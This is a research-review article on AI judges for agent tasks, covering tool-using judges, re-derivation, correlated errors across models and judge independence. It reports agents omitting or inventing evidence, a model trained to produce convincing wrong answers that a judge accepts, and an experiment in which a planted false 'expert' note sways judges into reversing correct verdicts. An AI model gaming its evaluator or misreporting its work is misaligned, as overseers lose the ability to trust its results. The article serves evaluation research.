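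The evidence for tools is stronger over the whole benchmark. A judge that passed everything would average an F1 of about 67, and nine of the 13 models without tools scored lower. With tools, GPT-5-mini averaged 72.41 and DeepSeek 77.34. GPT-5-mini gained most on slide presentations, where it could open the finished presentation and look at it, and its F1 rose from 45.05 to 76.28.

It is unclear how far the findings on search apply to ordinary questions. The researchers excluded tasks with short, easily verified answers because they wanted to test judges on harder ones. They also kept only *Mind2Web 2* tasks with many acceptable answers, and they gave the judge a scoring guide written by human annotators. Tools might help more on a question with one short answer if a single page is enough to check the answer, or less if the model can already answer correctly without them.

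### What goes wrong when the judge can look

Only about 6% of DeepSeek's errors on multi-hop search came from failing to use a tool or choosing the wrong one. In about 40% it misread what the tool returned, and in about 54% it had the right evidence but reasoned to the wrong verdict. In one of the paper's examples, from a different part of the benchmark, an agent was told to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, and it left one copy of each file where it was. The judge found all seven pairs of duplicates and considered the strict reading of the instruction, but decided the agent's reading was "defensible" and passed the run.

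More browsing wouldn't fix errors like that one, and more reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5-mini's F1 on multi-hop search rose from 75.69 to 79.19 at its highest reasoning setting, while DeepSeek's fell from 82.14 to 79.31 when it reasoned before answering. Both models are from 2025, and current ones would presumably misread fewer pages.

Tools sometimes made a judge worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.76 to 62.72 when it could inspect the files. GPT-5-mini lost almost ten points on broad search tasks when the researchers ran it in a different agent framework.

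In their survey, You and colleagues also found uneven gains. On existing tests in which the judge picks the better of two answers, they compared five judges that use tools or several cooperating models with three that only reason. On RM-Bench, a judge that runs code scored 83.7, while the reasoning-only judges scored between 70.4 and 73.9. The other four judges that use tools or several models scored between 50.2 and 66.9. On JudgeBench, the best reasoning-only judge scored slightly higher than the one that runs code.

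This comparison is weaker evidence than *AJ-Bench* because the judges are built on different models, so a low score may have little to do with tools. The tests are also largely chat, maths, coding and general reasoning questions, where the two answers often contain everything needed to choose between them. Looking things up can help only if evidence is missing and the judge can reach it. You et al. acknowledge that such tests only partly measure how well a judge seeks evidence.

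### Inspecting the result directly

A program can check an agent's edits to a spreadsheet by inspecting the file itself. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) took this approach, building fixed checking programs for 33 desktop applications. After the agent finishes, the program reads the saved file, the application's database or its internal settings, and tests each requirement. The researchers compared these programs with an AI judge on 120 completed tasks that people had also graded. The AI judge read the agent's log, picked the steps most likely to matter and examined their screenshots. It could also request more screenshots.

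The programs matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the AI judge matched it on 95. On individual requirements the gap was much smaller, 97.3% against 92.2%. It grew to 15 percentage points for whole tasks because one wrong decision on a requirement is enough to change a task's verdict.

The AI judge's main handicap was its evidence. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot can look right, but the file shows that both values are in one cell. An AI judge that could open the file would probably have caught many of these errors too, given GPT-5-mini's gains on office tasks in *AJ-Bench*.

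The programs were also unreliable at first. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple practice tasks and had a language model grade the results alongside the programs. The model and the programs disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of those errors, and the programs' agreement with people on the 120 tasks rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. A language model thus helped to expose errors in a checker that was more accurate than the AI judge, which is a practical reason to use both, provided they don't make the same mistakes.

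The comparison somewhat favours programs, because the researchers left out 17 tasks with requirements that no program could reliably check. For example, a program may find an arrow and two boxes in a diagram but be unable to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them.

Web research has few equivalents of the saved file. A shop sets its own prices, so a program that reads a wardrobe's price from the shop's page is close to checking the fact itself. But a publication list on a university website is only someone's record of what a researcher wrote.

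### Errors that survive when every claim checks out

A judge that goes through an answer claim by claim can miss whatever the answer leaves out. *AJ-Bench* explicitly instructed its search judges to ignore completeness. A *Mind2Web 2* tree can detect an omission if the task specifies what the answer should contain. When an agent was asked for Nobel Prize winners from 2004 to 2024 and stopped at 2014, the missing years were easy to identify. But if the task is to find every paper by an author, the tree can't have a branch for a paper that nobody knows about.

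An agent may also omit evidence it found, such as a page that contradicts its conclusion. A judge can use the log to compare the pages the agent opened with what it reported, but this takes careful reading. Wang and colleagues grouped omitted and invented evidence together in their tests of reasoning, and the best judge that read whole logs caught only 38.0% of these errors.

An answer can also be wrong even if every fact in it is true. For example, an agent might answer the pie-menu question with the author's second paper when it should have chosen an older one. A judge can't catch this mistake by checking the pages the agent cites for the paper's author or date.

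A cited page may be wrong, but Gou and colleagues assume that cited pages are truthful, and their judge accepts a claim if one cited page supports it. In the case they left out of their error count, the agent answered 2016 and cited one source that gave 2016 and another that gave 2017. The judge passed the answer, and under the same rule it would also have passed 2017. Requiring two sources to agree would expose this conflict, but it helps less when both sources took the date from the same place.

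Source quality is a related problem. In the film task, the agent's evidence for the Chinese release date of *Deadpool & Wolverine* was a video of a press event and a Reddit post, although the task required credible sources. A judge that checks only whether a page contains the claim would accept either.

In another *AJ-Bench* case, the agent had to find and fix a bug in a computer-vision program. One layer of the network was set up for 256 input channels when it needed 512, but the agent changed something unrelated. The judge read the whole file, spent most of its effort tracing the effects of the agent's change, and never checked the size of the faulty layer. *AJ-Bench* attributes this to a lack of expertise and to distraction by the agent's edit. Looking for the bug before seeing the edit might have helped the judge find it if distraction was the main problem, but not if lack of expertise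 was.

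## Working the answer out again

A judge that checks an answer one claim at a time can miss an older paper that the agent never mentioned. It has a better chance of finding that paper if it answers the question itself. Re-derivation has four steps:

1. The judge works through the whole task and reaches its own answer.
2. It puts both answers into the same form, so that "192k" matches "192,000".
3. It compares them and passes the agent's answer if they match.
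4. If they differ, it looks for evidence that settles which of them, if either, is right.

The second step is a common source of false fails. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes graders, mostly rule-based ones, that rejected correct answers because the model had written them in an equivalent mathematical form or used a different convention. In *Explore Before Committing* (2026), which covers web research agents, a language model groups answers that refer to the same thing before the votes are counted. Matching too loosely is also a risk, because a conference paper and its later journal version may have almost the same title when only one can be the author's first paper.

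The fourth step can take little work because the judge now has two answers to compare. Suppose the agent's paper for the pie-menu question is from 1999 and the judge's is from 1997. If both are by the right author, the agent's answer is wrong, and the judge doesn't need to know whether an even older paper exists. If the agent's paper were the older one, the judge would have ruled out its own answer but not yet confirmed the agent's. For a chain of lookups, the judge can compare the two logs and investigate the first lookup where they differ.

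Software testers have used a similar method for decades. They need a way to tell a program's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls this a test oracle. Some programs have no test oracle because working out the correct output by hand is too difficult. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described a substitute, the pseudo-oracle. This is a second program written separately to the same specification, so that testers can run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

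Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A pseudo-oracle is neither, because the two programs it compares may make the same mistake, and the second may be wrong where the first is right. A judge that works out the answer again has the same two weaknesses.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose the agent is right with probability *p* and the judge with probability *q*, independently of each other. When both are wrong, their answers match with probability *c*. They then agree on the right answer with probability *pq*, and on a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*c*, so

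$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)\,c}$$

Suppose *p* and *q* are both 0.6. Out of 100 questions, the agent and the judge are both right on 36 and both wrong on 16. If *c* is 0.1, their wrong answers match on 1.6 of those 16, so 36 of their 37.6 agreements, or 96%, are right. If *c* is 0.6, their wrong answers match on 9.6, and only 79% of their agreements are right. So even a judge that gets 40% of the questions wrong can provide good evidence if its mistakes rarely match the agent's.

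How often two wrong answers match depends partly on the question. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *c* is 1, and this agent and this judge would be right 69% of the time when they agree. A question about a paper's title has a huge number of wrong answers, so two random guesses would almost never match. Agents don't guess at random, though, and two that both miss the author's oldest paper may well both report the second oldest.

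Disagreement is harder to interpret because it doesn't show who made the mistake. In the same example, with *c* at 0.1, there are 62.4 disagreements. The agent is right in 24 of them, the judge is right in 24, and neither is right in 14.4. A judge that fails every disagreement therefore fails 24 of the agent's 60 correct answers, or 40%. If the judge's errors are independent of the agent's, this share is always 1 − *q*, however good the agent is.

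Some safety systems avoid this problem because they don't need to know which side is wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs gave different results. A red signal delays a train, which is usually acceptable for the sake of safety, but a benchmark that fails 40% of correct answers is not much use.

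If the judge settled every disagreement correctly, all 60 correct answers would pass. The only wrong answers to pass would be those the judge also reached, so 97% of passed answers would be right with *c* at 0.1, and 86% with *c* at 0.6. Gathering evidence at the fourth step can therefore remove the false fails, but it can't catch mistakes that the agent and judge share, because the judge skips that step when the answers match.

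### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. This costs about N times as much as writing one program, so interest was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models have made programs cheap to write. The method depends on separately written programs failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested.

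Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests on all 27 and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

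The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which it can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor understanding of geometry and not to the specification, because they had corrected the specification after an earlier experiment. Using two universities didn't prevent shared faults either, since every shared fault in their preliminary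 analysis involved programs from both. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several shared faults.

The experiment covered one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. It also counted tests on which two programs failed, whether or not their wrong outputs matched. So it is good evidence that failures cluster on the same inputs, but it doesn't measure *c*. If the failing programs gave different outputs in any of the 1,255 cases, comparing those outputs would have exposed the failure.

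Programs built on the same misunderstanding don't always fail on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight tests exposed it in more than one program.

Two earlier experiments with separately written programs could have missed shared faults, because the researchers assumed an output was correct whenever both programs agreed on it.

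### How often language models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured *c* for many models on multiple-choice questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Models compared | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
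|---|---|---|
| 71 models, four options | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, up to ten options | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 15 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 14 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 12 | 27% |

The first two rows come from Kim and colleagues and the others from Ding, whose chance figures account for the models' preferences for particular option letters. The comparison with Opus 4.7 isn't statistically significant, and all three Claude samples are very small. Still, a *c* of about 0.6 seems realistic for four-option questions.

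Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

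Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because a question can have one wrong option that most models tend to choose. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, two models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Many pairs still shared more mistakes than expected after the researchers accounted for how often other models chose the same wrong answers.

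*c* covers only what happens once both are wrong. Models also tend to be wrong on the same questions, as Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same inputs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this, which in the symbols used here is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = (1-p)(1-q) + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' errors. The probability that both are right increases by the same amount.

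Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured this correlation on reasoning problems. It was 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. With *p* = *q* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.6, a judge that passes every match and fails every mismatch would get these results:

| Correlation of errors | Passed answers that are right | Right answers failed | Wrong answers passed |
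|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 40% | 24% |
| 0.47 | 74% | 21% | 41% |
| 0.68 | 73% | 13% | 48% |

As the correlation rises, the judge fails fewer correct answers but passes twice as many wrong ones, so it becomes more like a judge that passes everything. The last row is probably too favourable, because two attempts by the same model are also likely to have a higher *c*.

Using a judge from another model family helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models evaluate the same true or false claims. In one set of tests, they read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' error rates mattered about as much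 as the correlation, so a judge from another family is a poor choice if it makes many more mistakes.

More accurate models share a larger proportion of their mistakes, but they make fewer of them. Suppose the agent and judge are each right 90% of the time, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and *c*, the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, is as high as 0.8. Then about 95% of the answers they agree on are right. But people tend to want a second opinion on questions where models are right much less than 90% of the time.

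Liu also tested agreement among four models from different families: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each solved every problem once without seeing the others' work. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, all four agreed on 85% of the problems, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time.

The GPQA figure is shaky, because the reported rates imply that the four models agreed on only about 26 questions and were wrong on six of those. Something in the set-up probably held the models back, since their most common answer was right on just 37% of the GPQA questions, while Ding measured 63% for Sonnet 4.6 alone on 48 of them. It is still plausible that agreement is less reliable on multiple-choice questions than on maths problems, because models that get a multiple-choice question wrong have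 only three wrong answers to choose from.

Models are more likely to all fail the same question when it has no answer options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 18 frontier models GPQA questions without the options. All 18 were wrong on 10 of 79 questions, compared with almost none when the options were included. They didn't necessarily give the same wrong answer, and their answers may well have differed more without a list to choose from. Web research questions don't come with options either, so an agent and judge may often both be wrong on a hard one. Whether comparing their answers reveals this depends on *c*.

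### Where shared mistakes come from

One source of shared errors is training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions that had since been resolved. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, although the models come from three companies. The paper suggests that this is partly because all three learned from much of the same public internet, and it also mentions similar architectures and similar methods of training on human feedback. These explanations are reasonable, but the correlations alone can't show how much each contributes.

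For web research, search results are likely to matter more. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), an agent based on Qwen 3.5-27B answered each of 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions 20 separate times. The most common answer was right on 62.5% of them. When the runs missed a question, they tended to give the same wrong answer, so voting could not recover the right one. *ArcticSwarm* attributes this to every run using the same search tool on the same collection, which led them all to the same prominent documents.

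The runs' search paths overlapped by 0.178 on average, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), but two runs can follow mostly different paths and still be misled by the same page. The runs also shared a model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of searching from that of training. A team of agents that worked together got 82.6% right with the same number of tokens, so keeping runs completely independent can reduce accuracy when the aim is to find the answer.

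For the pie-menu question, an incomplete publication list could mislead both the agent and the judge. If both find the same university profile that leaves out the author's early work, they will report the same wrong title. This can happen even if both reason well, and a better model would have the same problem unless it looked for another list.

The judge can also repeat the agent's reasoning errors. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* tested this on web questions from GAIA, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both agent and judge. The judge normally breaks a check into small, specific questions. Without this step, it tended to solve the whole task again, which reportedly left it open to the same reasoning errors as the agent. About 87% of the answers it flagged as wrong were wrong, but it missed many other wrong answers. This judge could see the agent's work, so the result doesn't show that re-derivation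 would fail with a different model that starts afresh.

When a question is ambiguous, the agent and judge can also agree on an answer that the person asking didn't want. Liu found that when all the models gave the same wrong answer to a GPQA question, they had usually applied the same convention, such as reporting a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use. In the pie-menu question, "first paper" might or might not include a workshop abstract. If the agent and judge both exclude abstracts, they will agree but may both be wrong.

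Sometimes the models are right and the reference answer is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found seven on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that the reference counted as wrong. In six of the seven, the reference answer was a mistake or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, but they inflate estimates of how often models share mistakes. They also give a judge reason to check the reference whenever several models agree on a different answer.

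*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) explains why shared causes matter. Answers can agree strongly and still be wrong only if most of the mistakes are the same wrong answer. The researchers re-rendered questions without changing their meaning. On questions where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer typically accounted for 67% to 75% of its mistakes, depending on the model. Two wrong attempts at such a question would therefore match about half the time, even if many other wrong answers are possible.

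### Dividing a budget between solving and checking

Re-deriving an answer takes roughly as much work as the agent's own research if the judge uses a similar model. Tool-call counts from Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is much more work than checking each clue in a list, but that the difference is much smaller for a chain like the pie-menu question.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) studies the related question of whether a developer with a fixed amount of computation should have a model produce more solutions to a problem or check each solution more times. It finds that the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. If both follow power laws, a developer with 100 times as much computation would produce about 16 to 22 times as many solutions and check each one about five to six times as often.

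That result concerns picking the best of many solutions to reasoning problems, which a judge can usually work through from the text it has. A judge of a single answer can't ask the agent for more solutions, but it can either re-derive the answer several times or check the one it has. The BrowseComp results from Zeng and colleagues support checking when the answer is easy to check.

Having one model solve a question repeatedly gives a misleading sense of certainty. In the runs that Ding analysed, GPT-4.1 answered each GPQA question 50 times. At least 40 of the 50 answers agreed on 77% of the questions, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. GPT-4.1 is an old model and answered without reasoning first. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 answered each of 48 questions ten times, and it was wrong on 36% of the questions where at least eight answers agreed.

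Adding more models also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. However, the judges were labelling short items that required no research.

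Running attempts in stages and stopping once they agree can save more computation than changing the maximum number of attempts. With Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used an average of 19.8 attempts instead of 50 and was wrong just as often. Liu had two models solve every problem and brought in two more only if the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the accuracy of the full panel with an average of 2.2 calls per problem instead of four. On GPQA and the hardest maths problems, the first two models disagreed 60% to 70% of the time, so the method avoided far fewer calls.

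A judge can also save effort within a single question by re-deriving only part of the answer. For the pie-menu question, it could confirm the 2015 paper and its two authors from the library record, then search afresh only for the earlier papers, because that is the step that has no good certificate.

### Re-deriving a sample

A developer with thousands of answers to grade might use a cheap judge for all of them and work out the answers again for only a random sample. The sample shows how often the cheap judge is wrong, and the developer can use that error rate to correct the overall score.

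Let *s* be the share of right answers that the cheap judge passes, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the agent's true success rate is *t*, the judge will pass a share *ts* + (1 − *t*)*f* of all its answers. Solving for *t* gives

$$t = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - f}{s - f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

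The Auto-Eval Judge passed 14 of 21 right answers and 9 of 21 wrong ones, so *s* is 0.667 and *f* is 0.429. If a developer raised an agent's true success rate from 40% to 60%, this judge's pass rate would rise by less than five points, from 52.4% to 57.1%.

The formula reverses this shrinkage, but it also magnifies random error. With 1,000 verdicts, the 95% margin of error on the observed pass rate is about 3 points either way. Dividing by *s* − *f*, which is only 0.238, widens this to 13 points, even if the developer knows *s* and *f* exactly, and 42 answers are far too few for that. The 95% interval for *s* − *f* runs from about −0.05 to 0.53, so this judge may not be able to tell right answers from wrong ones at all, in which case the formula is useless.

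A larger sample helps, but only if the judge is reasonably good. Suppose the developer re-derives 200 answers, of which 80 are right and 120 wrong, and the cheap judge grades 1,000 others. These are the approximate margins of error for a true success rate of 40%, assuming that every re-derived label is correct:

| How the developer estimates the success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| The 200 re-derived answers alone | ±7 points |
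| Corrected verdicts, *s* = 0.667 and *f* = 0.429 | ±31 points |
| Corrected verdicts, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10 | ±6 points |

With the Auto-Eval Judge's error rates, the developer would do far better to ignore the 1,000 verdicts and count the right answers in the sample. Even the much better judge narrows the margin by only about a point, although it would help more with a larger number of verdicts.

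The error rates also have to be measured on the agent being scored. Kim and colleagues used models' own answers as keys for grading other models, and found that a judge gave too much credit to less accurate models, especially those from its own company. They recommend measuring the errors separately for every pair of judge and model. Suppose a new agent is right 60% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing than the old agent's, so the judge passes more of them and *f* rises from 0.429 to 0.55. The judge then passes 62% of the new agent's answers. A developer who still uses the old *f* would calculate a success rate of 80%.

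Re-deriving answers doesn't always produce correct labels. If the judge that re-derives the sample makes some of the same mistakes as the agent, it will label those wrong answers as right, and the correction will treat them as right too. People who examine only the disagreements won't find these errors, so they should also examine a random selection of the agreements. If they check 60 and find no mistakes, as many as 5% of the agreements could still be wrong.

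## What it means to keep judge and agent separate

A judge that works out the answer again does the agent's job. Bhonsle and colleagues had ruled this out for their Auto-Eval Judge, but changed their minds after it made an error on the pie-menu question. Their rule and their later conclusion conflict less than they seem to, because judge and agent can be separate in at least five ways, and a judge that solves the task gives up only one of them.

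| Separation | What it means | What it guards against | Does re-derivation break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | The judge doesn't do the task | A judge that defends its own answer | Yes |
| Information | The judge doesn't see the agent's reasoning | Persuasive mistakes | No, and blind re-derivation strengthens it |
| Model | Judge and agent run on different models | Favouritism and shared mistakes | No |
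| Workspace | Neither can change what the other reads | Leftover files and tampering | No, but the judge needs more access |
| Interest | Nothing rewards the judge for a particular verdict | Inflated pass rates | No |

A judge that re-derives answers can share the agent's model, files and log, but it doesn't need to.

*Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a system that produces example searches for training research agents and clearly separates the roles involved. A main agent splits a question into parts, a search agent answers each part, and a third agent uses web tools to check those answers and the final one. The system redoes any step that fails. The paper's rationale is that solving such questions is hard while checking a proposed answer is fairly reliable. That is a good reason to separate the roles when an answer is easy to check, but a poor one at the fourth hop of the pie-menu question,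 where checking the answer takes much the same search as finding it.

### What the Auto-Eval Judge kept apart

The Auto-Eval Judge had role separation, since it could not do the task itself, but it lacked two of the other kinds of separation. It relied on the agent's log, and it sent its factual and coding checks to Magentic-One, the same system as the agent, so the agent's own planner and web browser could do part of the judging. If Magentic-One tends to stop at the first publication list it finds, it may well stop at the same list when it checks the answer.

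The design also lets people give the judge a finished solution, or the steps that human annotators took. A judge with a finished solution has the answer and is still just as separate from the agent, so the rule against solving the task can't be meant to keep the answer from the judge. On the pie-menu question, the judge went wrong by accepting the log, which the rule didn't prevent.

### Answering before looking

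An agent's reasoning can persuade a judge that a wrong answer is right. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak judges overrate wrong answers that come with fluent reasoning. Strong judges are more selective, but high-quality reasoning that leads to a wrong answer can still mislead them. Asking the judge to check the reasoning as well gives it many steps to verify, and a judge that can't tell whether the answer is right is unlikely to do better with the steps.

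One remedy is to have the judge solve the problem before grading the agent's answer. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using school maths problems and a small judge, Qwen3-4B, that could solve about 93% of them. The wrong answers it graded were unusually convincing, because they came from a model that had learned to get its answers accepted by such a judge.

| What the judge did | Wrong answers passed |
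|---|---|
| Graded the answer in front of it | 90.6% |
| The same, with instructions to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure | 71.9% |
| Wrote down its own answer first, with the agent's answer in view | 1.2% |
| Solved the problem without seeing the agent's answer | about 1% |

Telling a judge to recompute an answer it has already seen evidently doesn't produce an independent answer. The judge could solve nearly all of these problems, but it still accepted most of the wrong answers when given that instruction. Making it commit to its own answer first removed almost all of these errors, even when it could see the agent's answer. The two middle results come from a sample of 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer.

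Zhou also explains why this works. A judge that commits first and accepts only a match can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{agent wrong}) \le P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{agent wrong})$$

If the judge is wrong on about 7% of these problems and passes 1.2% of the wrong answers, its mistakes match the agent's roughly one time in six. That is far below the rate of about 60% that other researchers measured on multiple-choice questions, as one would expect when the answer can be any number.

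The experiment also favoured the judge because the agent had to answer without working through the problem and got only about 20% right, which made the judge much the better solver. The benefit was smaller on programming problems. Each judge picked the best of 16 programs, and Zhou measured the gap between how often the judge passed its pick and how often the pick worked. Writing its own solution first cut the gap from 38 percentage points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Blind re-derivation therefore helps only a judge that can solve the task.

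Hiding the log permanently would also be a mistake, because a judge given only the reply has no evidence of procedural faults that the reply doesn't show. When Mohammadi reran his reply-only judge on the same customer requests and replies with a different output format, the share of these faults that it flagged fell by up to 54 percentage points.

### A false note from a reviewer

A judge may also receive someone else's verdict before it reaches its own. A developer might pass on a colleague's comment, for example, or the result of a cheaper first check. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether judges that gather their own evidence can resist such a verdict when it is wrong.

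The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. They graded about 980 finished agent runs from five datasets, which covered web research, file organisation, databases, work in a computer terminal and software repairs. The judges had the agent's full log and tools to investigate the result, such as web search or database queries. Each dataset also has a separate check that establishes whether the agent succeeded. The experiment had three steps:

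1. The judge graded each run three times, and the majority decided its verdict.
2. The researchers added one sentence to the judge's instructions. It claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and had confidently reached the opposite verdict.
3. The judge graded the run three more times.

The main measure is the share of the judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. The first column below averages the paper's figures for the five datasets, and the last column shows what happens if the judge receives a false note on every run it had graded correctly.

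| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | On web research only | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 36% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 14% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 6% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 27% | 74.7% | 66.8% |

With the notes, Opus 4.7 went from the most accurate judge to the least accurate. The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" matches its average. Individual results ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on databases (36 of only 47 verdicts). Sonnet 4.6 also produced the software and terminal runs, so its resistance to the notes there may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

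In one database task, an agent had to add 200 customer records. The judge ran much the same checks with and without the note and found all 200 records both times. Without the note, it passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.99. With the note, it wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, then added "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the run.

Brown and colleagues call it over-trust when the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to agree with the note. A panel of three language models compared the judge's work before and after each harmful reversal and classified 75% of Opus's reversals and 67% of Sonnet's as over-trust. In the rest, the judge invented support for the note or stopped investigating too early. The two open models' reversals were split more evenly among these three types.

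These percentages are less firm than the reversal rates. They come from a subset of runs and combine pass-or-fail verdicts with scores out of 100, where a change of ten points counted as a reversal. For pass-or-fail verdicts alone, over-trust made up 46% of harmful reversals across the four judges, and invented support 33%. The paper calls the Opus model 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others.

Some reversals are easier to defend than the database one. In a web research task, an agent had to identify East Asian string instruments on display at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It called one a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. The judge accepted this answer in two of three attempts without the note but rejected it every time with the note. A strict human grader might also have rejected it.

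The Claude judges reversed themselves somewhat more often in the runs they investigated longest. Difficult runs probably take longer to check and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't prove that more investigation makes a judge easier to sway.

The wording of the note mattered. In a related test, Sonnet 4.6 was the judge and had to mark which kinds of error a failed run contained. Telling the judge that certain errors were present shifted its answers two to three times as far as asking it to check for them. An expert's claim had about twice the effect of a claim from an earlier AI judge. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average across the four judges and five datasets.

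The note came from a supposed reviewer and was placed in the judge's instructions, where an agent normally can't write. The experiment therefore directly supports keeping other people's verdicts from a judge, but it gives only indirect evidence about the effect of the agent's reasoning. When the researchers moved the note into the log, as a message in the agent's turn, its effect on Sonnet 4.6 fell by almost half. The note still cited an expert, though, which an agent's ordinary reasoning does not. An agent would also usually argue for a pass. On web research, the judges were better at resisting notes that claimed success, which overturned 14% of correct fails, than notes that claimed failure, which overturned 53% of correct passes.

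A warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut the share of correct verdicts that Sonnet reversed after reading the note from 18% to 5%. The note always contradicted the judge, so it was right whenever the judge had been wrong, and the warning also cut the share of wrong verdicts that Sonnet corrected from 30% to 12%. About a third of such corrections, across the four judges, came from better investigation. In one, an agent had claimed that a director's list of favourite films included *Fanny and Alexander*. The web page with the list was blocked, and the judge at first assumed that the claim was true. After reading the note, it found an archived copy and saw that the film wasn't on the list.

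It would be better if the note prompted the judge to look again without pressuring it to agree. Having the judge record its verdict and evidence before reading the note might do that, since committing first worked so well in Zhou's experiment. Brown and colleagues always gave the judge the note at the start, so they didn't test this.

### Separate models, separate interests

AI judges tend to favour agents built on related models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored how well agents handled customer complaints, and each favoured its own model family more than any other. GPT-5 showed the weakest preference.

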